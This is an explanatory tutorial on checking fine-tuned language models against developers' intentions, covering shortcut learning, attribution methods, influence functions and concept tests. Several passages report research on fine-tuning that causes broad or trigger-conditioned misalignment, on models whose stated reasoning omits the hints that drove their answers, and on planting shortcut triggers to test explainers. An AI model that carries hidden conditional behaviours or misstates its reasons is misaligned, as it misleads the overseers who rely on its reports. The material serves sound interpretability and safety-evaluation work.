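# Checking a fine-tuned model against human intention with local explanations and latent-space analysis

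## What a fine-tuned model is checked for, and with what

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained machine-learning model on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. A language model first acquires a general command of language from a very large body of text, and developers then fine-tune it on examples of the task they have in mind. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes two common forms. With medium-sized models such as BERT, a text model from Google, developers usually add a small output layer and train on labelled examples from one domain. To make a chat assistant, they train a larger model on pairs of prompts and responses, and then on human preferences. Both forms change the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model at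 one moment of its training. To find out what fine-tuning did, developers compare the fine-tuned model with the checkpoint from before fine-tuning, which is called the reference model.

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, each of which produces 768 activations for every word or piece of a word. These 768 numbers can be treated as coordinates, so that an input becomes a point in a 768-dimensional space, called the latent space of that layer. Inputs that the network handles similarly tend to lie near each other in this space, and fine-tuning moves the points.

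The intended behaviour is what the developers want the model to do and, where it matters, what they want it to base its decisions on. For example, a website might fine-tune BERT as a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to flag abusive comments. Its developers want the classifier to react to insults and not to the names of social groups. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, studied a real classifier of this type and found that it often reacted to group names rather than insults. It flagged a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa that contains the word "black" but abuses no one.

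### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Developers normally test a classifier on examples held back at random from the same collection as the training data, so any regularity in the training data is also present in the test data. If most of the collected comments that mention Muslims happen to be abusive, a classifier that flags the word "Muslim" will be right about most of them in both sets. Such a feature is called a shortcut. It predicts the right answer in the training data but has no proper connection with the task, and relying on it does not lower the classifier's accuracy on this kind of test.

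*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it was reduced to random guessing when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The researchers wanted the network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured that rule over the others.

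Large datasets also contain shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a small model on a standard dataset for this task and reached 89.4% accuracy. The same architecture, trained on the hypothesis alone, still reached 61.6%, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. Many of the labels can evidently be predicted from the wording of the hypothesis.

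That result shows that a shortcut was available, but not how much the full model, which did see the premise, relied on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested this difference on two models, BERT and its relative RoBERTa. One pattern in the inference data, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten, yet neither model relied on it. BERT relied on three other patterns that RoBERTa did not use. Statistics about the data can therefore identify possible shortcuts, but only examining the model can show which ones it uses.

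A comment classifier can score well overall and still fall far short of what people intended. On a large public set of comments, Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT classifier was right 92.6% of the time on average. When they split the test comments into 16 groups, by eight social identities and by whether the comment was toxic, accuracy in the worst group was 59.0%. Kennedy and colleagues trained a classifier on about 24,000 posts from the social network Gab, then ran it on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained group names but no hate speech outside quotations. It wrongly flagged more than a fifth of them. Both measurements depended on someone already suspecting that group names were a problem.

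### Three kinds of fault

The comment classifier that flags group names reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. Its answers stay mostly right while new inputs resemble the training data, but this fault causes harm when they no longer do. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from others. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there.

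Fine-tuning can also have unwanted effects outside the task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on datasets of 6,000 questions with incorrect answers, each dataset covering a single domain such as health, law or car maintenance. Every dataset led to harmful or hostile answers on unrelated questions, and subtly wrong training answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they went against what its developers and users would want. The rate was highest on questions about safety and harm, but everyday questions about dealing with other people also got bad answers,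 and a test limited to car maintenance would have missed both.

The remaining kind of fault is a behaviour that appears only under some condition. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, and its score on a test of truthfulness did not drop. But when the researchers changed a question so that the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat. With 20% code in the mixture, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the plain questions but rose to 22.3%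 when an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string.

In these experiments the researchers chose the bad data themselves, so they knew roughly what to look for. A planted fault is one that researchers train into a model on purpose to see whether a check finds it. The developers of the comment classifier do not know what faults to look for. To find wrong grounds, they can start from comments they already have and ask why the classifier judged them as it did. To find a side effect, they need inputs from outside the task. A hidden behaviour is harder still to find, because ordinary inputs trigger it only if one of them happens to contain the condition.

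### Two kinds of check

A local explanation explains why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. The most common form, attribution, assigns a number to each part of the input. For a comment made up of the words x₁ to xₙ, Zhao and colleagues write these numbers as R(x₁) to R(xₙ), where R(xᵢ) is the contribution of the word xᵢ to the output. Suppose the classifier flags the comment "My Muslim neighbour thinks you are an idiot". If "idiot" receives a high number and "Muslim" one near zero, the classifier seems to have flagged the comment for the right reason. The reverse would suggest that it relied on a shortcut. Some methods compute the numbers by deleting words and measuring how the output changes, while others use the mathematics of the network. Kennedy and colleagues averaged such numbers over their test posts and listed the twenty words that contributed most to a verdict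 of hate. The list included slurs, but also "muslim", "jews" and "mexican".

Latent-space analysis uses the activations of one or two checkpoints, at one or more layers, on a set of inputs. It describes how the inputs' representations are arranged, or how they moved between checkpoints. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) groups the representations into clusters that each contain only inputs with the same label, then measures the distances between clusters. For labeling each word's part of speech, the method needed 3,936 clusters for the smallest BERT model before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. In the standard BERT model, fine-tuning pushed clusters with different labels apart but largely kept their relative positions.

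Movement in latent space is not in itself a sign of a fault, since fine-tuning for a legitimate task also moves the points. For the comment classifier, a developer should check where particular comments end up, for instance whether harmless comments about Muslims lie among the other harmless comments or among the abusive ones. A developer can also subtract the reference model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same input and at the same layer. This activation difference isolates what fine-tuning changed, but it is a list of numbers that somebody still has to interpret.

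Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computed, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. An explanation can mislead people by being plausible but not at all faithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation can only measure plausibility, because people who could see whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any method will be faithful everywhere, and ask for measurements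 of how faithful a method is on a given model, task or set of inputs.

A plausible explanation can mislead people checking a model against an intention, because it matches what they hope to find. When an attribution highlights the insult, the developers of the comment classifier have the least reason to question it.

### From an intention to claims that can fail

"React to insults and not to group names" is too loose for a check to contradict. The developers have to state which parts of the input should matter, which should not and which behaviour must stay as it was, and give each statement a measure and a threshold. Suppose they are updating a classifier that is already in service, so that the old version is the reference model. Their claims might look like this, with thresholds chosen only for illustration:

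| Intention | Claim | Measure and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Insults should matter | Without its insult, an abusive comment looks much less abusive to the classifier | Predicted probability of "abusive" falls by at least 30 points on average |
| Group names alone should not matter | A harmless comment gets the same verdict with and without the group name | Predicted probability changes by less than 3 points on average |
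| No group should fare worse | Harmless comments about each group pass as often as other harmless comments | Accuracy for every group is within 5 points of the average |
| News reports should pass as before | The update does not flag more news articles than the old version | Share of flagged articles rises by at most 1 point |

Claims can also concern the explanations themselves. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) turns a belief about a model into a rule that states which words it applies to and the range in which their attributions should fall. It then measures the rule's coverage, the share of all words it applies to, and its validity, the share of those words whose attributions fall in the range. In its example, a classifier of film reviews gave the word "memorable" an attribution of 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1. From this one case, a reader might conclude that all words at least as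 positive count as strongly. The corresponding rule covered 1.6% of the words in the reviews and held for only 3.1% of those. Making it hold for 90% required widening the range to −0.01 to 1, at which point the rule means little more than that positive words rarely count against a review. The belief that the model ignores words such as "for" and "the" did better but still failed for about a third of them. A developer who looked at only a few sensible explanations would not have discovered that either belief was unreliable.

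Claims about what must stay the same need a definition of change. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, supply one. Let M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on be successive versions of a model, and let B be a measure of some behaviour, such as accuracy or the rate of refusals. A behavioural shift occurs at version t when

|B(Mₜ) − B(Mₜ₋₁)| > ε

where ε is a threshold that depends on the measure and the application. In their example, M₀ is a language model that gives medical advice, M₁ is the same model after fine-tuning on medical knowledge, and M₂ is M₁ with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. B is how often the model tells users with urgent symptoms to call for help at once. The rates are 80%, 90% and 20%, and ε is 50 percentage points. The step from M₀ to M₁ changes B by 10 points and is no shift. The step from M₁ to M₂ changes it by 70 points and is one, although it involved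 no training, since the definition covers any intervention on a model.

The choice of B affects what counts as a shift. Ciaperoni and colleagues introduce B as the share of prompts on which the advice changed, but the percentages they use are rates of correct advice. A rise from 80% to 90% correct could mean that the advice changed on 10% of the prompts, all for the better, or on as many as 30%, with some patients now receiving worse advice than before. The threshold ε is also a judgement. At 50 points, a fall from 90% to 45% would not count as a shift, though few hospitals would accept it. Comparing each version only with its predecessor also misses a slow decline over many updates, so a developer should compare the latest version with the first as well.

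A list of claims cannot fully capture an intention. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to write down, which is why people use machine learning for such problems. Someone writing claims for a car-maintenance assistant, for example, is unlikely to think of including its advice on friendships. A model can therefore satisfy every claim on the list and still do something its developers would reject on sight.

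No statistic determines which features on the list are illegitimate. In film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found words that correlate with positive or negative labels about as strongly as many known shortcuts do, but reviewers use those words to express opinions, so a sentiment classifier should use them. Group names can be relevant too, because whether a sentence is hateful can depend on whom it is about. When Kennedy and colleagues deleted 25 group names from all their data, accuracy on the news articles rose from 78% to 90%, but the share of hateful posts that the classifier caught fell from 67% to 60%. The developers should therefore require the classifier to use group names in context, which is why the claim in the table covers only harmless comments. Ravuru and Srivastava's automatic search for shortcuts in comments returned ten features that both of their classifiers used. Most were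 mentions of social groups, but one was derogatory language, which a comment classifier is meant to detect. Someone who knows the forum and its abuse, such as an experienced moderator, has to strike that one off the list and rule on less obvious entries, such as how often a comment uses "you".

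## Computing a local explanation

To attribute a classifier's score to the words of a comment, a developer has to choose which number to explain, which input to compare the comment with, and how to divide the difference in that number among the words. Common methods make these choices differently, so they can give different answers about the same model and comment. The following example illustrates this with a classifier small enough to work out by hand.

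Suppose its score for abuse is

f(a, b) = 2a + 3b + 4ab

where a is 1 if the comment contains an insult, b is 1 if it contains a group name, and each is otherwise 0. An insult alone scores 2 and a group name alone scores 3. Together they score 9, because the term 4ab, called an interaction, adds 4 points only when both are present. The comment to explain is "My Muslim neighbour thinks you are an idiot", which contains both. The input for comparison, called the baseline, contains neither and scores 0.

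### Gradient times input

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the score changes when the feature xᵢ changes slightly and everything else stays the same. Gradient times input multiplies it by the feature's own value:

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient for the insult is 2 + 4b, which is 6 because the group name is present. The gradient for the group name is 3 + 4a, which is 7 because the insult is present. In this example, each gradient equals the amount the score falls when someone deletes that word. But the gradients add up to 13, although there are only 9 points to explain, because each includes the whole 4-point interaction.

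A language model represents each input word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the developer adds up the products over that list to get one number per word. The method needs access to the model's parameters, but it takes only one forward pass to compute the score and one backward pass to compute the gradients, which is less compute than any other method in common use.

The gradient can also miss a feature entirely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though x alone produced the rise. Classifiers often reach such flat regions when they are very confident.

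### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to collect gradients all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x instead of only at the end:

IG(xᵢ) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient along a straight line between the two inputs. In the example, a and b both equal α, which rises from 0 to 1 along this line. The insult's gradient, 2 + 4α, grows from 2 to 6 and averages 4. The group name's gradient, 3 + 4α, grows from 3 to 7 and averages 5. The two attributions add up to 9, because integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline.

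A computer approximates the integral with a sum over discrete steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to approximately the correct total, and to use more steps if the attributions do not.

The choice of baseline matters more. For text, the same authors recommend an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no actual word. A developer might instead compare the comment with a version that keeps "Muslim" and omits only the insult. Then only a changes along the line, so the insult gets 6 and the group name gets 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a similar case with the function x₁x₂ and point out that both results are valid because they answer different questions.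 The second baseline shows what the insult adds to a comment that already mentions Muslims, but it cannot reveal that the classifier relies on the group name.

### LIME

Developers who can see only a model's outputs can use LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. Make many variants of the comment by deleting random words.
2. Run the classifier on each variant and record its score.
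3. Give each variant z a weight π(z), which is higher the closer the variant is to the original.
4. Fit a simple linear model g to the recorded scores and read its coefficients as attributions.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²

summed over the variants, while a limit on the number of words in g keeps the explanation short. The example has only four variants, with scores 0, 2, 3 and 9. If all four have equal weight, the best linear model is −1 + 4a + 5b. It predicts 8 for the full comment instead of 9, because no linear model can reproduce the interaction. If each deletion cuts a variant's weight to a third, the attributions become 5 and 6. As the weights concentrate further on the original comment, they approach 6 and 7, the answer from gradient times input. The choice of weights thus decides how much of the interaction each word gets, and no rule says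 which weights are right.

The number of variants matters too. A comment of 20 words has over a million possible variants, so LIME works from a random sample, and two runs with different samples can disagree. When Ribeiro and colleagues timed LIME with 5,000 variants, it took under three seconds to explain a model built from decision trees. An explanation for an image network took around ten minutes. A poor linear fit on the variants is a sign that the coefficients describe the classifier badly.

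Their paper also shows why people use such methods. A classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism was 94% accurate on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

### Shapley values and SHAP

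Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to a model, the calculation starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time in every possible order, and averages what each feature contributes when it arrives. With v(S) for the score when only the features in the set S are present, and n for the number of features, the Shapley value of feature i is

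φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other features. The example has two orders. If the insult comes first, it adds 2 and the group name then adds 7. If the group name comes first, it adds 3 and the insult then adds 6. The averages are 4 for the insult and 5 for the group name.

Integrated gradients gave the same numbers because this interaction is a simple product, which both methods split evenly. The two methods do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values give each feature half.

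An exact calculation needs the scores of all 2ⁿ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond 20 features. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, a family of ways to approximate Shapley values, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Its best-known version, KernelSHAP, is a form of LIME with particular weights. These weights make the linear model match the score exactly for the baseline and the full comment, and they weight the variants in between so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values when all subsets are used. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that LIME's usual weights divide non-linear effects quite differently.

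SHAP also needs a definition of an absent word. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected score after seeing only the words in S, but their practical approximations assume that words occur independently. The original definition can create a false alarm about a shortcut. Take a classifier with the score 9a, which ignores group names, and data in which half the comments contain both an insult and a group name and the rest contain neither. Seeing the group name then implies a score of 9, so the original definition gives the insult and the group name 2.25 each. If SHAP instead varies the two independently, the insult gets 4.5 and the group name 0. Sarpong and Commey report a long dispute about which definition is better, but the independent version is safer for finding out what a model uses. However, it produces unnatural texts, and Zhao and colleagues note that models can still make highly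 confident predictions on such texts even when they make no sense to people.

The calculations for the example come out as follows:

| Method | Insult | Group name | Access | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 7 | Parameters | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 5 | Parameters | Usually 20 to 300 pairs of passes |
| LIME, equal weights | 4 | 5 | Outputs | Often thousands of runs |
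| LIME, weight cut to a third per deletion | 5 | 6 | Outputs | Often thousands of runs |
| Shapley values | 4 | 5 | Outputs | 2ⁿ runs if exact, fewer with sampling |

All the methods rank the group name first here, but they agree less on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

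### Logit or probability

A classifier usually computes a raw score f, called a logit, and converts it into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). If the score in the example is a logit, the probability is 50% for the baseline, 88% for a comment with only an insult, 95% for one with only a group name, and 99.99% for one with both.

At 99.99% the curve is almost flat, so gradient times input, applied to the probability, gives both words less than a tenth of a percentage point. A developer might conclude that neither matters. Shapley values give the insult 21 points and the group name 29, which add up to the rise from 50% to almost 100%. LIME can also be applied to either probabilities or logits. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a linear model fits logits more naturally, since its output and the logits can both take any value, but its coefficients then show less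 directly how the final probability would change.

Each of the developers' claims should be tested on the scale it is stated in, even if the logit scale better shows what the classifier responds to. One claim in the previous section was that deleting the insult would lower the probability by at least 30 percentage points. Here the probability falls by less than 5 points, because the group name alone keeps it at 95%. The same deletion lowers the logit from 9 to 3, which looks like a success.

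### What the 5 says about the intention

The group name's attribution is 5 out of 9, but only 3 of those points contradict the developers' intention that a group name alone should not count. The group name adds those 3 points by itself. The other 2 are its half of the interaction, which may be consistent with the intention, since the developers may want the classifier to use group names in context.

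The attribution cannot separate these two parts. Classifiers with the scores 4a + 5b and b + 8ab would receive the same integrated gradients and Shapley values for this comment, 4 for a and 5 for b. On a harmless comment that mentions a group, however, the group name would add 5 points to the first score and 1 point to the second. The attribution of 5 is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it does not measure how badly the classifier treats harmless comments.

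To measure that, the developers should explain a harmless comment. With a = 0, the interaction disappears, and every method in the table assigns the group name a value of 3. Adding the group name raises a harmless comment's predicted probability from 50% to 95%. That is a change of 45 points, but the developers' claim allowed less than 3 points. They would have missed this if they had explained only comments that the classifier was right to flag.

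### Explaining text that a model writes

A chat assistant writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The response therefore has no single score to explain. The usual substitute is its log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens:

F(x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the response. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this target and leaves the choice of attribution method open.

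The simplest method deletes one prompt token and measures how much less likely the same response becomes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines a token's score as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose a comment-moderation assistant writes a three-token response with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so the whole response has probability 0.36. If deleting the group name from the prompt lowers only the first probability, to 0.1, the whole response's probability falls to 0.072. The group name's score is log(0.36/0.072), or about 1.6.

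*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes the scores of all the chosen prompt tokens together. It runs the model once on the original prompt and once with those tokens masked, keeping the response fixed, then passes the difference in log-likelihood back through the network to the tokens in one backward pass. Where two changing quantities multiply each other, it splits the interaction equally, which in the comment example would again give 4 and 5. A token that made the response less likely gets a negative score. In a deletion test, the method did best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks.

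The log-likelihood of a whole response also depends on wording that is separate from the verdict. If the assistant writes "This comment insults a Muslim neighbour and should be removed", deleting "Muslim" from the prompt makes this response less likely, even if the decision to remove the comment had nothing to do with religion. Longer responses are more affected by such details. Developers can instead restrict the target to the few tokens that state the verdict, as Liang and colleagues' definition allows.

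This restriction creates a new problem when a model reasons at length before it answers. By the time the model writes its verdict, its reasoning already mentions the Muslim neighbour, so removing "Muslim" from the prompt may barely affect the verdict. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes this effect in models that reason about images. Attribution links the final answer strongly to the intermediate reasoning but only weakly to the parts of the image that the reasoning relied on.

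*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces influence on the output back to the prompt through the text the model has already written. For every generated token, the method computes how much it depends on each earlier token, discards negative values and scales the rest to sum to 1. It then adds up the influence along all paths that lead back to the prompt.

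Suppose 30% of the influence on the verdict comes directly from the insult, 10% directly from the group name, and 60% from a sentence of reasoning. Of the influence on that sentence, 20% comes from the insult and 80% from the group name. A check that ignored the reasoning would pass this response, because the insult has 30% direct influence and the group name only 10%. When the influence through the reasoning is included, the insult has 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 42% and the group name has 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 58%.

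In tests on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the graph improved the measured quality of attributions by up to 40% on average. But it discards negative values, so it cannot show which words counted against the verdict. It also assumes that influence passes along the paths in proportion.

All these calculations keep the response fixed, so a developer checking fine-tuning can compute attributions for the same prompt and response in both the reference model and the fine-tuned model, as Ciaperoni and colleagues propose. But without the group name, the model might have reasoned differently and reached another verdict, and no attribution for the original text can show this. The developers have to let the model answer the changed prompt afresh, preferably several times, since its answers vary. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) extends LIME to do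 this. Its method changes the prompt, measures how far the model's outputs shift and fits a linear model to the shifts. It works for models that developers can reach only through an online service, but the model must generate a new response for every variant of the prompt.

### Influential training examples

An explanation can point to training examples instead of words in the input. If the training comments that most influenced a verdict share only the word "Muslim" with the flagged comment, the developers have found a possible shortcut and its likely source.

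The direct way to measure an example's influence is to remove it and train the model again, which is far too slow to do for every example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) estimates the result without retraining. With L for the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, the influence of a training example z on the output for an input x is

influence(z, x) = ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

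Here ∇L(z) is the direction in which the example pushes the parameters, ∇L(x) is the corresponding direction for the output under examination, and H describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. In the sign convention of *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive value means the model would be less confident in its output if it had been trained without that example.

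The method needs the training data as well as the parameters. For large models, H is so big that developers have to approximate it or leave it out. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that ranking 378,000 training examples for a model with 7 billion parameters costs $320 with a gradient method and $30 with a method that compares activations.

The rankings can be unreliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the measured effects of removing or reweighting a language model's training examples. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), simple text matching beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

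A correct ranking of examples can still make a poor explanation. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) fine-tuned three small models and tested how well up to 25 selected examples accounted for an output. Common selection rules, such as taking the highest-ranked examples, often did worse than choosing at random. The highest-ranked examples tend to include unusual ones that influence almost every output, as well as near-duplicates.

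### Sensitivity to a concept

Attribution to words is awkward when developers are concerned with something broader than any word list can cover. For example, a comment can refer to a religious group by naming a place of worship or a holiday. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a method for testing a concept that people define with examples.

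The developers collect comments that refer to religious groups and a random set of other comments, and record the model's activations for both at one layer. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell the two sets apart from their activations. The direction v at right angles to the probe's dividing line represents the concept. For a given comment x, the sensitivity of the classifier's logit h to the concept is

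S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

where the gradient is taken with respect to the activations. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards the concept makes the verdict "abusive" more likely. This number explains one output. The TCAV score summarises a whole class, as the share of its inputs for which S(x) is positive.

Even a random set of examples produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random comments, and accept a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. The score doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a value of 1 could mean a tiny positive effect on every abusive comment. TCAV also needs access to activations and gradients, and someone has to think of the concept first.

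### The model's own stated reasons

A language model can also generate a written explanation of its answer, either when prompted for one or in the reasoning that precedes the answer. This requires no access to the model's parameters and almost no extra computation. But the model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not describe what determined the answer.

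Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user believes a certain wrong answer, and checking whether a model that gives this answer mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young then tested openly available reasoning models, running separate keyword searches on their reasoning and on the answers shown to users. The hint was acknowledged in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers.

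*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same data, which covers 12 models, 498 questions and six kinds of misleading hint. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. The reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, with rates ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Developers who rely on stated reasons should therefore read the reasoning as well as the answer, and not assume that one model's result holds for another.

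These figures do not carry over directly to shortcuts. Some of the models may have given the wrong answer even without the hint, and a keyword search can find a mention of the hint but cannot check whether the text describes its effect correctly. A hint is also easy to mention because it is in the prompt, whereas a tendency acquired in fine-tuning, such as a slight tendency to flag comments about Muslims, may never appear in the reasoning.

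A more direct test is to change the part of the prompt given as decisive in the model's explanation. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes this approach, in which stated reasoning counts as faithful if the model's answers to the original and changed prompts both match what the reasoning implies. If the assistant writes that it removed a comment because of the word "idiot", the developers can delete that word and ask again. If the decision stays the same without "idiot" but changes when they delete "Muslim" instead, the stated reason was wrong.

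## Testing the explanation method on planted faults

Two attribution methods can give opposite accounts of the same output. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to a BERT sentiment classifier's output for a sentence containing the name "eastwood". Gradient norm, which scores each word by the length of the gradient for its embedding, gave the name the highest score. Gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier rated films by the people in them could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

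Such conflicts are common. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), discussed in the previous section, compared six methods on eight models and found that they often disagreed. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* used LIME and integrated gradients to rank the same written explanations for 10,880 questions. The two methods agreed on the best explanation only about a fifth of the time.

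Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since the methods define a contribution differently. But developers who want to find shortcuts need to know which method finds them. They can't test the methods on the model they are checking, because they don't know what it relies on, so they need to use a model for which they already know this.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues make such a model by planting a shortcut in the training data. Their protocol has six steps:

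1. Choose a type of shortcut. In the simplest type, one made-up word decides the label: "#0" means negative and "#1" means positive.
2. Copy some real examples, insert one of these words at a random position in each, and set the label to match the word, whatever the text says. Add these examples to the training data, and make a separate test set in which every example contains the shortcut.
3. Fine-tune one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
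4. Run both models on the special test set. The first should score close to 100% and the second about 50%, which is chance.
5. Apply each attribution method to the first model's outputs on this test set.
6. Measure how often the method ranks the planted words at the top.

The fourth step shows that the model uses the shortcut. In the special test set, only the planted words are related to the labels, so a model can beat chance only by using them. The BERT models trained with a shortcut scored at least 99.7% on these test sets, and those trained without one scored 50%. On ordinary film reviews from the SST2 dataset, planting a shortcut lowered accuracy from 93.1% by an average of only 0.6 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have revealed the fault.

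The researchers also planted two kinds of two-word shortcut. In the first, "#0" or "#1" decides the label only if another special word is present. In the second, both words are present and whichever comes first decides the label. They also put single special words into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so the model had to learn the combination.

Their main measure, precision, is the share of the planted words that appear among the method's top k words, where k is the number of planted words. For a one-word shortcut, it is the share of texts in which the method ranks the planted word first. SST2 texts average 20 tokens, so a random ranking would score about 0.05. The table gives the results on SST2 for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time.

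| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
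| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The placeholder is BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word, or the LSTM's token for an unknown word. On BERT, gradient norm found almost every planted word, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline missed the single planted word in 71% of the texts. On the LSTM, however, gradient norm was the worst method, and integrated gradients found the single planted word every time.

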